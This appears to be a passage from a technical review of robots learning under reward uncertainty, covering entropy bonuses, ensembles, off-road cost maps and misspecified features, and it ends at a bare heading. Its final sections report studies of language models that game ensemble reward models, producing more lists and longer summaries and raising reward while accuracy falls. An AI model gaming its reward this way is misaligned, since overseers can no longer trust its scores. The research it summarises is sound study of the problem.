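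But a robot that remembers its failures can try the more likely behaviour first and the other second, which takes only 1.2 attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that assuming no memory is a strong restriction. The assumption is more realistic when a failed attempt gives no clue about what the user wants.

### Obstacles that appear after training

Most of the robot experiments come from the 2021 paper, and they changed the robot's surroundings instead of its reward. In one, a simulated arm learned to push a puck to a goal. Eysenbach and Levine then placed three 3-centimetre-wide blocks across the direct path. A policy trained with almost no entropy bonus (α = 0.00001) always took the same route and almost always hit the blocks. A policy trained with α = 0.01 had learned many routes and often got the puck around them.

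Experimenters used a two-dimensional navigation task to test whether adding random noise to a standard policy would work as well as using a maximum-entropy policy. The robot started near the top left of a map and had to reach the bottom right, losing 10 points for every step in a red region. (The printed reward formula rewards distance from the goal, presumably because of a missing minus sign.) The maximum-entropy policy moved predictably near the red regions and varied its path later, where mistakes mattered less. When the experimenters added an L-shaped obstacle, this policy often found a way around it, while the standard policy always ran into it. Adding random noise to the standard policy's actions also got the robot past the obstacle, but the noise sent the robot into the red regions too.

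The most demanding test used an arm that inserts a peg into a hole. For each policy, the experimenters searched for the most harmful small shift in the hole's position. Both policies succeeded almost every time at the smallest shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and neither did at larger shifts.

These results show the value of knowing several ways to do a task, but a forgotten penalty differs from a physical obstacle. The blocks stop the puck, so a policy with many routes can fail on some attempts and succeed on others. If the reward omits a penalty for crossing a fragile surface, the arm would cross it on some runs and still reach the goal, with no sign in its reward that anything had gone wrong.

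Eysenbach and Levine tested changed rewards on four standard simulated movement tasks. All the methods did well on the original reward, but only the maximum-entropy method did well under the worst reward in the set. That reward is r − log π, whose average is the expected reward plus the entropy. The test therefore scored each policy on the quantity that the maximum-entropy method was trained to maximise, except that training weighted the entropy by a temperature of 0.2. The result confirms that the mathematics works in practice, but it provides little evidence about how the method handles the reward errors that a designer is likely to make.

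### Training on a distribution of reward functions

An entropy bonus spreads the policy over all actions, including bad ones. If two actions earn 1 and a third earns 0, a maximum-entropy policy at a temperature of 1 takes the bad action about 16% of the time. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose spreading the policy only over actions that some plausible reward function favours. Their method, ROSA, draws n actions from the policy and a reward function from a distribution, and counts only the best of the n actions under that reward function:

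E[max(R(a₁), …, R(aₙ))].

An action gets credit for how much it raises this maximum above what the other n − 1 actions would reach. A second copy of an action that already does well adds nothing, so the policy does better by including an action that works well under another hypothesis.

Suppose each reward hypothesis favours a different action and gives every other action a reward of 0. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the best policy takes the favoured actions equally often for any n of 2 or more. With two hypotheses of probability 0.8 and 0.2, the best policy takes the favoured actions 80% and 20% of the time when n is 2, 67% and 33% when n is 3, and 55% and 45% when n is 8. A designer can therefore control the spread through the reward distribution and n. If the policy were trained on the average reward, it would always take the action favoured by the likelier hypothesis.

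In the garden, ROSA would suit a robot that shows the owner two plans and lets the owner pick. If the two plans differ, the owner's pick scores 8.2 on average, the same as for a robot that learns the owner's wishes before choosing. With n = 2 and the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best policy proposes the crossing 55% of the time. But a robot that drove the first plan it drew would average 4.4, less than the 4.8 for always crossing, and it would cross the moss on more than half of its runs even if the owner treasured it. The objective is optimistic because a bad action doesn't lower the score as long as a better one is in the same batch. CVaR is the opposite, since it concentrates on the hypotheses under which the robot scores badly.

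GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on small decision problems and language models, not on robots. In the test closest to an uncertain reward, a language model solved mathematics problems and eight judges scored its answers. Each judge gave 1 point to answers that matched its target, but only six, three or one of the eight had the right target, depending on the noise level, and the model did not know which. ROSA did better at all three noise levels than ordinary training that used the average of the eight scores. It also did better than two pessimistic methods, which used the lowest score or the mean minus one standard deviation.

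Both pessimistic rules handle this situation badly, so they are weak baselines. If one judge has a wrong target, no answer can satisfy all eight, so the lowest score is always 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. The other rule subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, so a right answer that six judges support scores 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. If only three support it, it scores 0.375 − 0.48, or about −0.11. An answer that no judge supports scores 0, so the model would learn to avoid the right answer. The same failure of monotonicity makes standard-deviation penalties risky for robots. The comparison shows that pessimism is a poor way to combine judges who are each either right or wrong, but not that a robot facing a possible hazard should be less cautious.

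### When robot policies disagree

A generalist robot policy is a large neural network that learns many tasks from recorded demonstrations. It receives camera images, the robot's position and an instruction in words, and produces a short sequence of movements. Many of these policies use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps, following a learned velocity field, until they represent the movements. The movements vary from one run to the next, but the user cannot tell from this variation whether the policy has learned what to do.

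Two copies of a policy can be uncertain in different ways at a fork where the left and right paths are equally good. If each copy goes left half the time, each is random, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but they agree completely. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, neither is random, and the 0.69 nats of entropy in their combined behaviour comes entirely from disagreement. More training data could remove the disagreement, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the randomness of copies that already agree.

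Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure the disagreement without being misled by the randomness. They fine-tune one base policy twice on the same data in different random orders. Comparing finished movements would not work well, because two policies in full agreement can still produce different movements by chance. The method instead follows one policy from the initial noise to the finished movement and, at each point on the way, asks how differently the other policy would move from there. In the ideal case, this gives the exact divergence between the two distributions over movements:

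KL(p¹‖p²) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u¹ₛ − u²ₛ‖² ds.

Here u¹ and u² are the two velocity fields, and s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished movement. Differences between the fields count most near s = 1 because they are weighted by s/(1 − s), which rises from 0 to 9 over ten steps.

This score predicted a policy's performance fairly well. Across ten long simulated household tasks, its rank correlation with failure was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three policies, where 1 means that success always falls as disagreement rises. It predicted failure better than every alternative that could be applied to each policy (six for one policy and four for each of the other two), including the simple distance between movements. Römer and colleagues also used the score to decide which demonstrations to collect for a real Franka arm that placed bowls, stacked them and put a Lego brick in a drawer. After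 150 demonstrations, average success was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative way of choosing them.

The score can also detect failures while the robot is working. Averaged over simulated and real tasks, its balanced accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. When the policy went on to succeed, the score stayed below the alarm threshold 81% of the time, compared with 58% and 54% for two methods that detect unfamiliar observations. Those methods can raise false alarms because an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a new piece of fruit on the table, is often harmless. Running the second policy added 89 milliseconds to each decision, increasing the base policy's time by about half. Versions that needed less computation were only slightly less accurate.

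Disagreement is therefore evidence about whether the training data settle how to act in a given scene, which can include what the user wants. When Römer and colleagues reworded the instructions in increasingly unusual ways, disagreement rose as success fell. But the score also rises when the policy has identified the goal but not how to grasp the object, so a high score doesn't show which of the two is uncertain. Römer and colleagues add that some scenes look simple but are hard, for example because of complicated contact between objects, and a score from the first camera image may miss this.

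The two policies are rough samples from a posterior over network weights, given the demonstrations. No reward function appears in the calculation, so their agreement does not mean that the reward is known. In Javed and colleagues' arm experiment, no demonstration entered the circle, and the data contained no information about whether it was good or bad. Two policies that imitated those demonstrations might still agree perfectly on how to reach the target. Policies can also disagree when the choice does not matter, such as at a fork with two equally good paths.

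Linking disagreement more closely to rewards would require training one policy for each reward hypothesis. The policies would then disagree where the unknown reward affects what the robot should do. In the garden, the policies for moss weights of 0 and −1 would both cross, and the policy for −10 would take the detour. However, their disagreement would not show how much reward the robot could lose by choosing wrongly. A policy for a weight of −1.6 would also take the detour, but a robot that crossed anyway would lose only 0.4 points under that weight, compared with 34 under −10. Both policies produce the same movements, so a robot that compares only movements cannot tell a minor preference from a serious hazard.

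## Ground vehicles that learn terrain costs from few demonstrations

Many off-road vehicles plan over a cost map, a grid over the ground in which each cell holds a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total cost. Unlike a policy that outputs only movements, a cost map records how bad a wrong choice would be. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so a robot that is unsure how much people want it to avoid mud is unsure what cost to assign to muddy cells.

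### One cautious weight per terrain

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that learns its reward from a few paths driven by a person. The researchers wanted the caution of the Lavaland planner without needing a proxy reward. The robot's reward has one weight per terrain, and each weight can only be −2, −1, 0 or 1. Three terrains then give 4³ = 64 candidate weight vectors, few enough for the robot to calculate the posterior probability of each.

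Adding up the posterior over all the other weights leaves a probability pᵢ(k) for each value k of terrain i's weight. The normalised entropy of that distribution measures how little the robot knows about the terrain:

Hᵢ = −Σₖ pᵢ(k) log₂ pᵢ(k) / log₂ |W|,

where |W| is the number of allowed values. H is 0 if the robot is sure of the weight and 1 if all the values are equally likely. (The paper prints the number of weight vectors in the denominator. With 64 vectors, H could never exceed 2/6, but the paper reports values up to 0.98, so the software must have used |W|.)

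The designer also sets a risk threshold ε. If Hᵢ is at least 1 − ε, the robot gives the terrain its lowest allowed weight. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean. With a smaller ε, the robot takes more risk.

Suppose the demonstrations cover a lot of road and one short stretch of gravel.

| Terrain | P(−2) | P(−1) | P(0) | P(1) | H | Mean | Weight if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
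| Gravel | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.993 | −0.65 | −2 |

If a cell costs 2 minus its weight, a shortcut over four gravel cells costs 16 and a detour over twelve road cells costs 12.6, so the robot stays on the road. At ε = 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.995 and gravel gets its mean weight. The shortcut then costs 10.6, so the robot takes it.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of danger because it doesn't depend on which values are in doubt. H is 0.5 for a terrain whose weight is equally likely to be −2 or 1, and also for a terrain whose weight is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rule would use the mean for both at any ε below 0.5, although the first terrain has an even chance of having the worst weight the model allows.

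### Mud in a simulated village

Ellis and colleagues tested the method in a 3-D simulated village with asphalt, grass and mud. A person drove a simulated wheeled robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. The robot then had to reach goals in three scenarios with mud on or near the route. One version of the method started from a uniform prior and another from a Dirichlet prior, which encodes a preference among terrains. They compared the method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which left the weight on mud at its starting value of 0, higher than the −0.304 it had learned for grass.

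| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of path on mud, uniform prior | 20.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of path on mud, Dirichlet prior | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of path on mud, maximum entropy | 31.2% | 17.2% | 89.9% |
| Path length, uniform prior | 335.8 | 436.0 | 454.6 |
| Path length, Dirichlet prior | 343.4 | 431.0 | 492.6 |
| Path length, maximum entropy | 327.0 | 267.2 | 465.0 |

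Both cautious versions stayed out of the mud completely in the second and third scenarios but not in the first. Avoiding the mud made the path over 60% longer in the second scenario but added little or no distance in the third.

The cautious rule did not affect these results. Ellis and colleagues set ε to 0.01, so a terrain needed an entropy of 0.99 to get the lowest weight. Mud's entropy was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the Dirichlet prior. Both robots therefore planned with posterior means (−0.687 and −1.253 for mud), which made them risk-neutral. This probably explains the first scenario, since a mean weight penalizes mud moderately and a short enough crossing can still be worthwhile.

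Mud looked bad on average because the allowed values average −0.5, while asphalt's weight was almost certainly 1. The uniform prior also ruled out vectors in which all three weights are equal. With asphalt at 1, that excludes only the case where grass and mud are both 1. If P is the probability that grass has a weight of 1, the mean for mud is −0.5 − 0.5P. The reported mean of −0.687 gives P = 0.37, which in turn gives the reported entropy of 0.981. Mud's mean weight therefore came from the prior and the list of allowed values, just as a lopsided prior would keep a risk-neutral robot off the lava.

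That P of 0.37 is odd because P was 0.2 before the demonstrations, so watching a driver avoid grass raised the probability that grass is as good as asphalt. The likelihood as printed may be the cause. It has no term for the rewards other routes could have earned, which Z̃ accounts for in inverse reward design, so it favours candidates that assign high rewards generally.

With ε at 0.05, the robot with the uniform prior would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2, but Ellis and colleagues did not report a drive with those weights. The robot had perfect terrain labels from the simulator and a map made in advance. Ellis and colleagues ran each scenario five times from the same starting point, so the very small p-values are evidence only that the robots behave consistently on these three routes.

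### What a fixed cost map gives up

The Lavaland robot compared several reward hypotheses each time it planned, whereas Ellis and colleagues' robot picks one weight vector at the end of training. An ordinary planner can use that vector with no extra computation, and the designer can read the weights before the robot sets out. Giving every uncertain terrain its lowest weight is close to Lavaland's per-step rule, but the robot does the calculation once for all future maps.

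The drawback is that the designer has to choose the level of caution without knowing the map. If every route on a new map crosses grass or mud, the robot with ε set to 0.05 treats the two terrains as equally bad and takes the shorter route. The posterior means, −0.258 for grass and −0.687 for mud, would have favoured grass, but the cost map no longer contains them. A robot that kept its posterior could detect that every route crosses uncertain terrain and use the means instead.

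### Sixteen networks instead of a posterior

A table of 64 vectors cannot represent the possible cost functions when a vehicle uses a neural network to compute cost from a dozen measurements of each patch of ground. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) replaced the posterior with an ensemble of 16 small networks that each learn a cost for every map cell. Their input is an 80-by-80-metre lidar map with features such as height, slope and roughness. The networks learned from about an hour of human driving.

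Training repeats four steps.

1. Take 7.5 seconds of human driving. The first position becomes the start and the last becomes the goal.
2. Pick one of the 16 networks at random and compute its cost map.
3. Plan a path on that map by simulating about two thousand random variations of the controls and giving more weight to those with lower cost. This method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), takes account of how the vehicle steers.
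4. Compare where the person and the planner went. Lower the cost of cells the person visited more, raise the cost of cells the planner visited more, and adjust the network accordingly.

If the planner cuts through a bush while the person drives around it, training raises the cost of the bush and lowers the cost of the trail. The costs stop changing once the two paths match. Cells on neither path get no direct correction, so the networks can learn different costs for ground that people rarely drove on.

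On the vehicle, all 16 networks assign a cost to each cell, and the map stores the CVaR of those costs. The setting ν runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the map stores the mean, at 0.9 the average of the highest tenth of the costs, and at −0.9 the average of the lowest tenth. If 14 networks give a patch of tall grass a cost of 1, one gives it 4 and one gives it 9, the stored cost is 1 at ν = −0.9 and 1.7 at ν = 0. At ν = 0.9 it is (9 + 0.6 × 4)/1.6 = 7.1, because a tenth of 16 networks is 1.6. If all the networks agree on a trail cell, its cost is the same at every setting.

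Like Lavaland's per-step rule, this calculation treats each cell separately, so the sum of the cell values along a route can be much higher than the CVaR of the route's total cost. But the planner only has to search one map, and the vehicle can change ν without retraining, unlike Ellis and colleagues' robot.

The best network ensemble also reproduced held-out human paths better than a hand-made map of tall obstacles. The average gap between planned and driven paths (the modified Hausdorff distance) was 1.79 for the ensemble and 3.22 for the map. An ensemble of simple linear functions did nearly as well, at 1.85, but its cost maps barely changed with ν. Sixteen linear functions of the same features, fitted to the same hour of driving, probably end up almost identical. They have little freedom to differ, so their agreement is not evidence that the costs are correct. The neural networks disagree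 more, but they also learn from the same drivers and features and can share an error.

### Interventions on a real course

Triest and colleagues then drove a full-size all-terrain vehicle around a 1.6-kilometre course with slopes and tall grass near Pittsburgh. A safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit something or missed a waypoint by more than 4 metres.

| Cost map | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
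|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle height | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Ensemble, ν = −0.9 | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Ensemble, ν = 0 | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Ensemble, ν = 0.9 | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

At the cautious setting, the vehicle took a longer way round grass about 25 centimetres high, which it drove through at the other settings. At ν = −0.9 it pushed through taller patches. Caution did not reduce the number of interventions, but there were so few that a difference of one means very little. The experiment is good evidence that learned costs work better than costs based on obstacle height, but it doesn't show that planning for the tail of the cost distribution prevented any interventions. Triest and colleagues call the choice of ν an open problem.

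### Costs from pretrained vision models

Lidar measures shape, so a bush and a boulder can look alike in its data. Later systems add features from vision foundation models, which are networks trained beforehand on very large image collections. *Velociraptor* (Triest, Sivaprakasam and colleagues, 2025) uses such features to learn costs and speed limits from about forty minutes of expert driving, with no hand-labelled images. It also has a separate test for unfamiliar ground, which groups familiar features into clusters and treats a cell as impassable if its features are too far from every cluster. Because this test doesn't estimate cost, it rejects harmless unfamiliar objects as well as dangerous ones.

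*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with a single network. The network divides the range of possible costs into bins and gives each cell a probability for every bin, and the vehicle takes the CVaR of that distribution. The network also learns to fill in parts of the map that the sensors have not yet seen, by comparing its predictions with the map the vehicle later built from closer up. The dataset holds roughly four hours of driving across all four seasons, with about half used for training and the rest for testing.

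The level of caution now rises a little at each step while the vehicle is going fast and falls while it is going slowly, so a vehicle that makes no progress gradually accepts riskier ground. This helps if the vehicle is held back by overestimated terrain costs, but could be a bad idea if it has slowed down in front of a ditch.

Triest and colleagues tested four versions on a snowy 1.4-kilometre course. The interventions in the second column include the collisions.

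| Version | Interventions | Collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravSUITE, no CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| TravSUITE with adaptive CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula with map filling | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Smaller network, no map filling | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |

The most informative event involved traffic cones, which were absent from the training data. Without CVaR, the vehicle planned a path straight through them, but with CVaR their cost was high enough that it drove around them on the grass. Cautious planning is meant for cases like this, and the two TravSUITE versions tested on the real vehicle differed only in how they used the predicted costs. However, this was only one set of cones on one course. The abstract's "80% fewer navigation errors" apparently compares the cautious version with the smaller network and counts that network's collision twice.

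It is also unclear why the cost distribution was wide at the cones. The training signal pushes a cell's cost up or down but does not directly train the network to predict how wide the distribution should be. With an ensemble, there is at least a reason for the members' predictions to differ where data are sparse. Triest and colleagues call their uncertainty estimate rudimentary and expect a more principled one to do better on unfamiliar ground.

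### What the vehicle is unsure of

Off-road researchers use "traversability" to mean either how acceptable it is to drive somewhere or whether the vehicle can physically do it. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) deals only with the second meaning. It measures traction, the ratio of a vehicle's achieved speed to its commanded speed, and learns a distribution over traction for each kind of terrain. The vehicle has a fixed, known goal of arriving as soon as possible.

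Suppose a vehicle commands 3 metres per second across 18 metres of vegetation, where traction is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The crossing takes either 6.7 or 20 seconds, an average of 13.3, but a planner that uses the mean traction of 0.6 predicts 10 seconds. If a detour takes 12 seconds, that planner chooses to cross, although even a risk-neutral vehicle should take the detour. A planner can use mean reward weights because total reward is linear in them, but travel time is inversely proportional to traction. Cai and colleagues instead simulate each path with the CVaR of traction, which is its average over the worst outcomes. If those are the worst half, the predicted crossing time is 20 seconds and the vehicle takes the detour.

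This spread is aleatoric, because it comes from chance or from differences the sensors can't detect. EVORA separately checks for terrain unlike anything in training and adds a penalty for it. In hardware tests, the check reduced the number of human interventions. In describing a later system, PIETRA, MIT's Aerospace Controls Laboratory argues that always avoiding unfamiliar terrain can be overly conservative. PIETRA builds physics into the network, so the vehicle can judge some new terrain without having driven on it.

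Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024), in *SALON*, use the vehicle's own ride as the evidence. Accelerometers and suspension sensors measure roughness, and a Gaussian process links it to pretrained visual features, giving a mean and a variance for each cell ahead. Within ten seconds of first driving on grass, the vehicle could distinguish smooth from rough vegetation. It can't learn about trees this way, so a person clicks on one tree in an image to mark all trees as costly. (The printed CVaR formula multiplies the variance where it should multiply the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a tail of one tenth, that adds 0.07 to the predicted roughness instead of 0.35.)

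Over five laps of a real course, SALON needed three interventions at its gentler setting and four at its faster one. Velociraptor needed four, at a higher speed, and the three older methods needed 19 to 23. Observers counted eight poor route choices by Velociraptor and two by SALON at each setting. SALON therefore needed about as few interventions as Velociraptor despite using far less data, and it chose better routes.

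| System | Evidence | What the uncertainty is about |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues | Driven paths | How much the driver values each terrain |
| Triest and colleagues, 16 networks | Driven paths | The cost that explains the driver's route |
| Triest and colleagues, Velociraptor | Driven paths and visual features | Whether the ground looks familiar |
| Triest and colleagues, TravSUITE | Driven paths and later maps | The driver's cost, including for ground not yet seen |
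| Sivaprakasam and colleagues | Felt vibration | How rough the ride will be |
| Cai and colleagues | Commanded and achieved speed | How well the vehicle will grip |

A cost learned from driven paths combines what people want with what the vehicle can safely cross. A driver who steers around tall grass may fear hidden rocks or may want to spare the meadow, and the learned cost is the same in both cases. When the 16 networks disagree about the grass, their disagreement doesn't show whether the uncertainty is about the rocks or the driver's wishes. This matters if the vehicle explores to learn more, because driving over the grass would reveal any rocks but could also damage a meadow the driver wanted to spare.

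Systems that learn from vibration or traction have the opposite weakness. A mown lawn gives a smooth ride and good grip, so each crossing makes the vehicle more confident that the lawn is good ground, regardless of what the owner wants. *PATH* (2026), a study of remotely driven off-road vehicles, similarly argues that existing methods tend to optimise one physical quantity, such as energy or vibration, and neglect the operator's preferences.

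In *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026) say that traversability depends on the terrain, the vehicle and the mission together, so no single label suits every robot. Their system starts from about 300 rules, written by a language model, about which of two terrains is easier. It then adapts to a new site when people compare regions in images. The system scores a patch of ground by comparing it with 16 learned prototypes and averaging their values. A patch that equally resembles prototypes worth 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.5, the same as a patch that clearly matches a prototype worth 0.5, so the planner treats uncertain ground the same as ground known to be mediocre.

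## An arm pushed for a reason it cannot represent

A vehicle can learn to penalize tall grass more from a driver who avoids it, whatever the driver's reason, but an arm that learns from pushes has a short list of features, which may not include the reason for a push. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a seven-joint arm that carries a cup too close to a person. The person pushes the arm away from their body, which also lowers the cup a little. The arm has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people, so under the perceptron's learning rule it learns that the person wants the cup lower, and it moves closer to the table for the rest of the task.

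Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if none of them is right. A full posterior does not solve this problem, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another.

### Five pushes and a false certainty

Suppose the arm has two equally likely hypotheses: the person wants the cup low, or they want it high. The person can push straight down, straight up, or sideways and slightly down. These pushes are worth 1, −1 and 0.2 to someone who wants the cup low, and −1, 1 and −0.2 to someone who wants it high. The arm assumes that people choose a push with probability proportional to exp(β × its worth), with β = 3. The person actually wants the cup further from their body, so they choose the sideways push every time.

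A sideways push has a probability of 0.083 if the person wants the cup low and 0.027 if they want it high. Neither hypothesis fits the push well, since a person who wanted the cup low would push straight down 91% of the time. But Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 3 to 1. After five sideways pushes, the arm assigns a 99.7% probability to the person wanting the cup low.

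The remedy is to treat β as unknown too. Suppose it is equally likely to be 3 or 0, where 0 means that the arm's hypotheses don't help predict which push a person will choose. With β = 0, each of the three pushes has a probability of one third, and five sideways pushes are about 1,000 times as probable as under the better hypothesis with β = 3.

| Pushes | Chance that the person wants the cup low, β fixed at 3 | The same chance, β unknown | Chance that β is 3 |
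|---|---|---|---|
| One sideways | 76% | 54% | 14% |
| Five sideways | 99.7% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| One straight down | 99.7% | 79% | 58% |
| Five straight down | nearly 100% | 99% | 99% |

The arm with an unknown β learns more slowly from a clear push, but repeated sideways pushes no longer lead it to conclude anything about height.

### Estimating the fit in real time

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) call β the robot's situational confidence. For demonstrations, which the robot can analyse afterwards, they calculate a joint posterior over 19 weight vectors and nine values of β. This would take too long while a person is pushing the arm, so they use a shortcut for pushes.

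1. Bend the planned trajectory in the direction of the push, and calculate how the known features change.
2. Find the smallest push u* that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. Compare its effort with that of the actual push u: β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].
4. Convert β̂ into a probability p that the known features explain the push.
5. Update the weights by ŵ ← ŵ + αp[φ(ξ_h) − φ(ξ)].

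Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ says how much people mind the effort. The idea is that people do not waste effort. Suppose a push has two components (k = 2) and λ is 1. If the person pushes with 5 units of force sideways and 1 down, the smallest push with the same effect on height is 1 unit down, so the wasted effort is 26 − 1 = 25 and β̂ is 0.04. If they push with 5 units down and 1 sideways, the wasted effort is 26 − 25 = 1 and β̂ is 1.

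The formula depends on a push's strength as well as its direction. A gentle push of 1 unit sideways and 0.2 down also has a β̂ of 1, although its direction is as hard to explain as that of the strong sideways push. The damage should be limited, because a gentle push changes the features less.

Step 5 is the perceptron's rule with the learning rate multiplied by p. At p = 1 the arm learns as before, and at p = 0 it ignores the push. To relate p to β̂, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and fitted one distribution of β̂ to the pushes that the features could explain and another to the rest. (The exact p also depends on how well the updated weights fit the change in features, so the arm has to solve for both together.)

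### What the pushes of real users showed

For those recordings, 12 people each corrected an arm carrying a cup by changing its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. Bobu and colleagues then calculated β̂ with and without the corrected feature in the arm's list. β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the feature (p = .0017) and close to zero when it didn't. Even pushes meant to correct a missing feature changed the known features noticeably, so an arm using the standard rule would have learned something false from them.

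A user study with 12 participants tested the full method. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the arm's list of features lacked the one the person had to correct. Participants saw the desired trajectory first, then did every task with both learning rules in two recorded rounds, for a total of 192 runs.

Bobu and colleagues measured regret as the gap between the features of the arm's trajectory and those of the desired one. When the feature was missing, regret was significantly lower with the new rule (p = .001). When the feature was present, the rules did about equally well (p = .9991), so the extra scepticism did little harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = .0046), but they did not rate the arm as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.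 This is unsurprising, since ignoring a misunderstood push about the cup's angle keeps it from spoiling the rest of the movement but leaves the cup at the wrong angle.

### When the wrong feature fits

The method assumes that when the arm has no feature for a person's reason, its existing features will explain the person's input poorly, but sometimes they explain it well. In the demonstration experiments, 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table. The arm had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the arm had no feature for, the posterior was nearly flat over the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

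The result changed when the arm started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also stayed well clear of the laptop, and one such path was enough to make the robot confident that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants' paths did not avoid the laptop. Given all 12 demonstrations, the robot was less confident but still favoured the explanation that the person cared about the laptop.

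A known feature can also look like a missing one. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the best path went straight down and stayed there. Single demonstrations fitted poorly, and the robot needed all 12 to recover the right weights with reasonable confidence. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot cannot tell from a low β whether its list of features or its model of human behaviour is wrong.

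They think expressive models are the hardest case, because the more reward functions a robot considers, the more likely one of them is to fit any single push. Only varied evidence from many situations can then show that no single reward function fits everything.

### Caution within the wrong set

Cautious planning does not help when the hypotheses leave out a feature the user cares about. Suppose the arm's hypotheses concern only the laptop and the table. A route that passes 10 centimetres from the user's chest earns 5 under every hypothesis, while a wider route over the edge of the laptop earns 4 or 1, depending on the hypothesis. The route near the chest is the better choice by average, worst case, CVaR over any fraction and minimax regret. If having hot coffee that close adds −10 to the user's true reward, the route actually earns −5, and no setting of λ or q would have changed the choice.

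False certainty also weakens caution about features the arm does represent. In the cup-height example, suppose a low path earns 1 if the person wants the cup low and −1 if they want it high. Before any pushes, the CVaR of that path over the worst 5% of the posterior is −1. After five sideways pushes, the arm with β fixed at 3 assigns "high" a probability of only 0.3%, and the CVaR rises to 0.87. A worst-case planner with 20 posterior samples would include the "high" hypothesis only about 6% of the time. The Kalman-filter arm has the same weakness, as Bobu and colleagues point out, because it assumes its list includes every preference.

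### Networks that make the same mistake

Learned reward functions can be confidently wrong too. Disagreement within an ensemble, such as the 16 cost networks on the off-road vehicle, reveals only the errors that differ between networks. Suppose five networks score a clumsy grasp at 7.5, 8, 8, 8 and 8.5 when its true value is 3. Even the lowest score is 4.5 points too high, and the mean minus two standard deviations is 4.4 points too high.

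The clearest evidence comes from language models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data but often disagreed about the outputs of a language model trained to score well on one of them. Ensembles of five therefore helped, especially when the members had been through separate pretraining. In a summarisation task where the system picked the highest-scoring of several summaries, such an ensemble beat the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. (The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of their errors.)

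The ensembles still rewarded some unwanted changes in the outputs. About 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers were. Summaries became twice as long. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the ensemble members all rewarded such changes, and that more conservative ways of combining their scores made little difference. They suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

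Later work explains why adding members does not remove the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from an imperfect reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n members, if the members are unbiased. But members fine-tuned from the same base model tend to have correlated errors, which averaging does not remove. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) divides the error into a part on which members disagree, which cancels in the average, and a shared part, which a policy can still exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against several evaluators eventually learned styles of reasoning that most of them endorsed, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

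A planner that subtracts a penalty for disagreement assumes that large errors come with large disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states this assumption as a bound on reward error in terms of measured uncertainty. The bound fails when ensemble members share a mistake. Training them independently makes the assumption safer but may not be enough. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied an ensemble that predicts a robot's motion, not its reward. Separate training roughly halved the ensemble's overconfidence, but 100 steps ahead, intervals that should have contained 68% of outcomes still contained only 15%.

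### The case for recording bad behaviour

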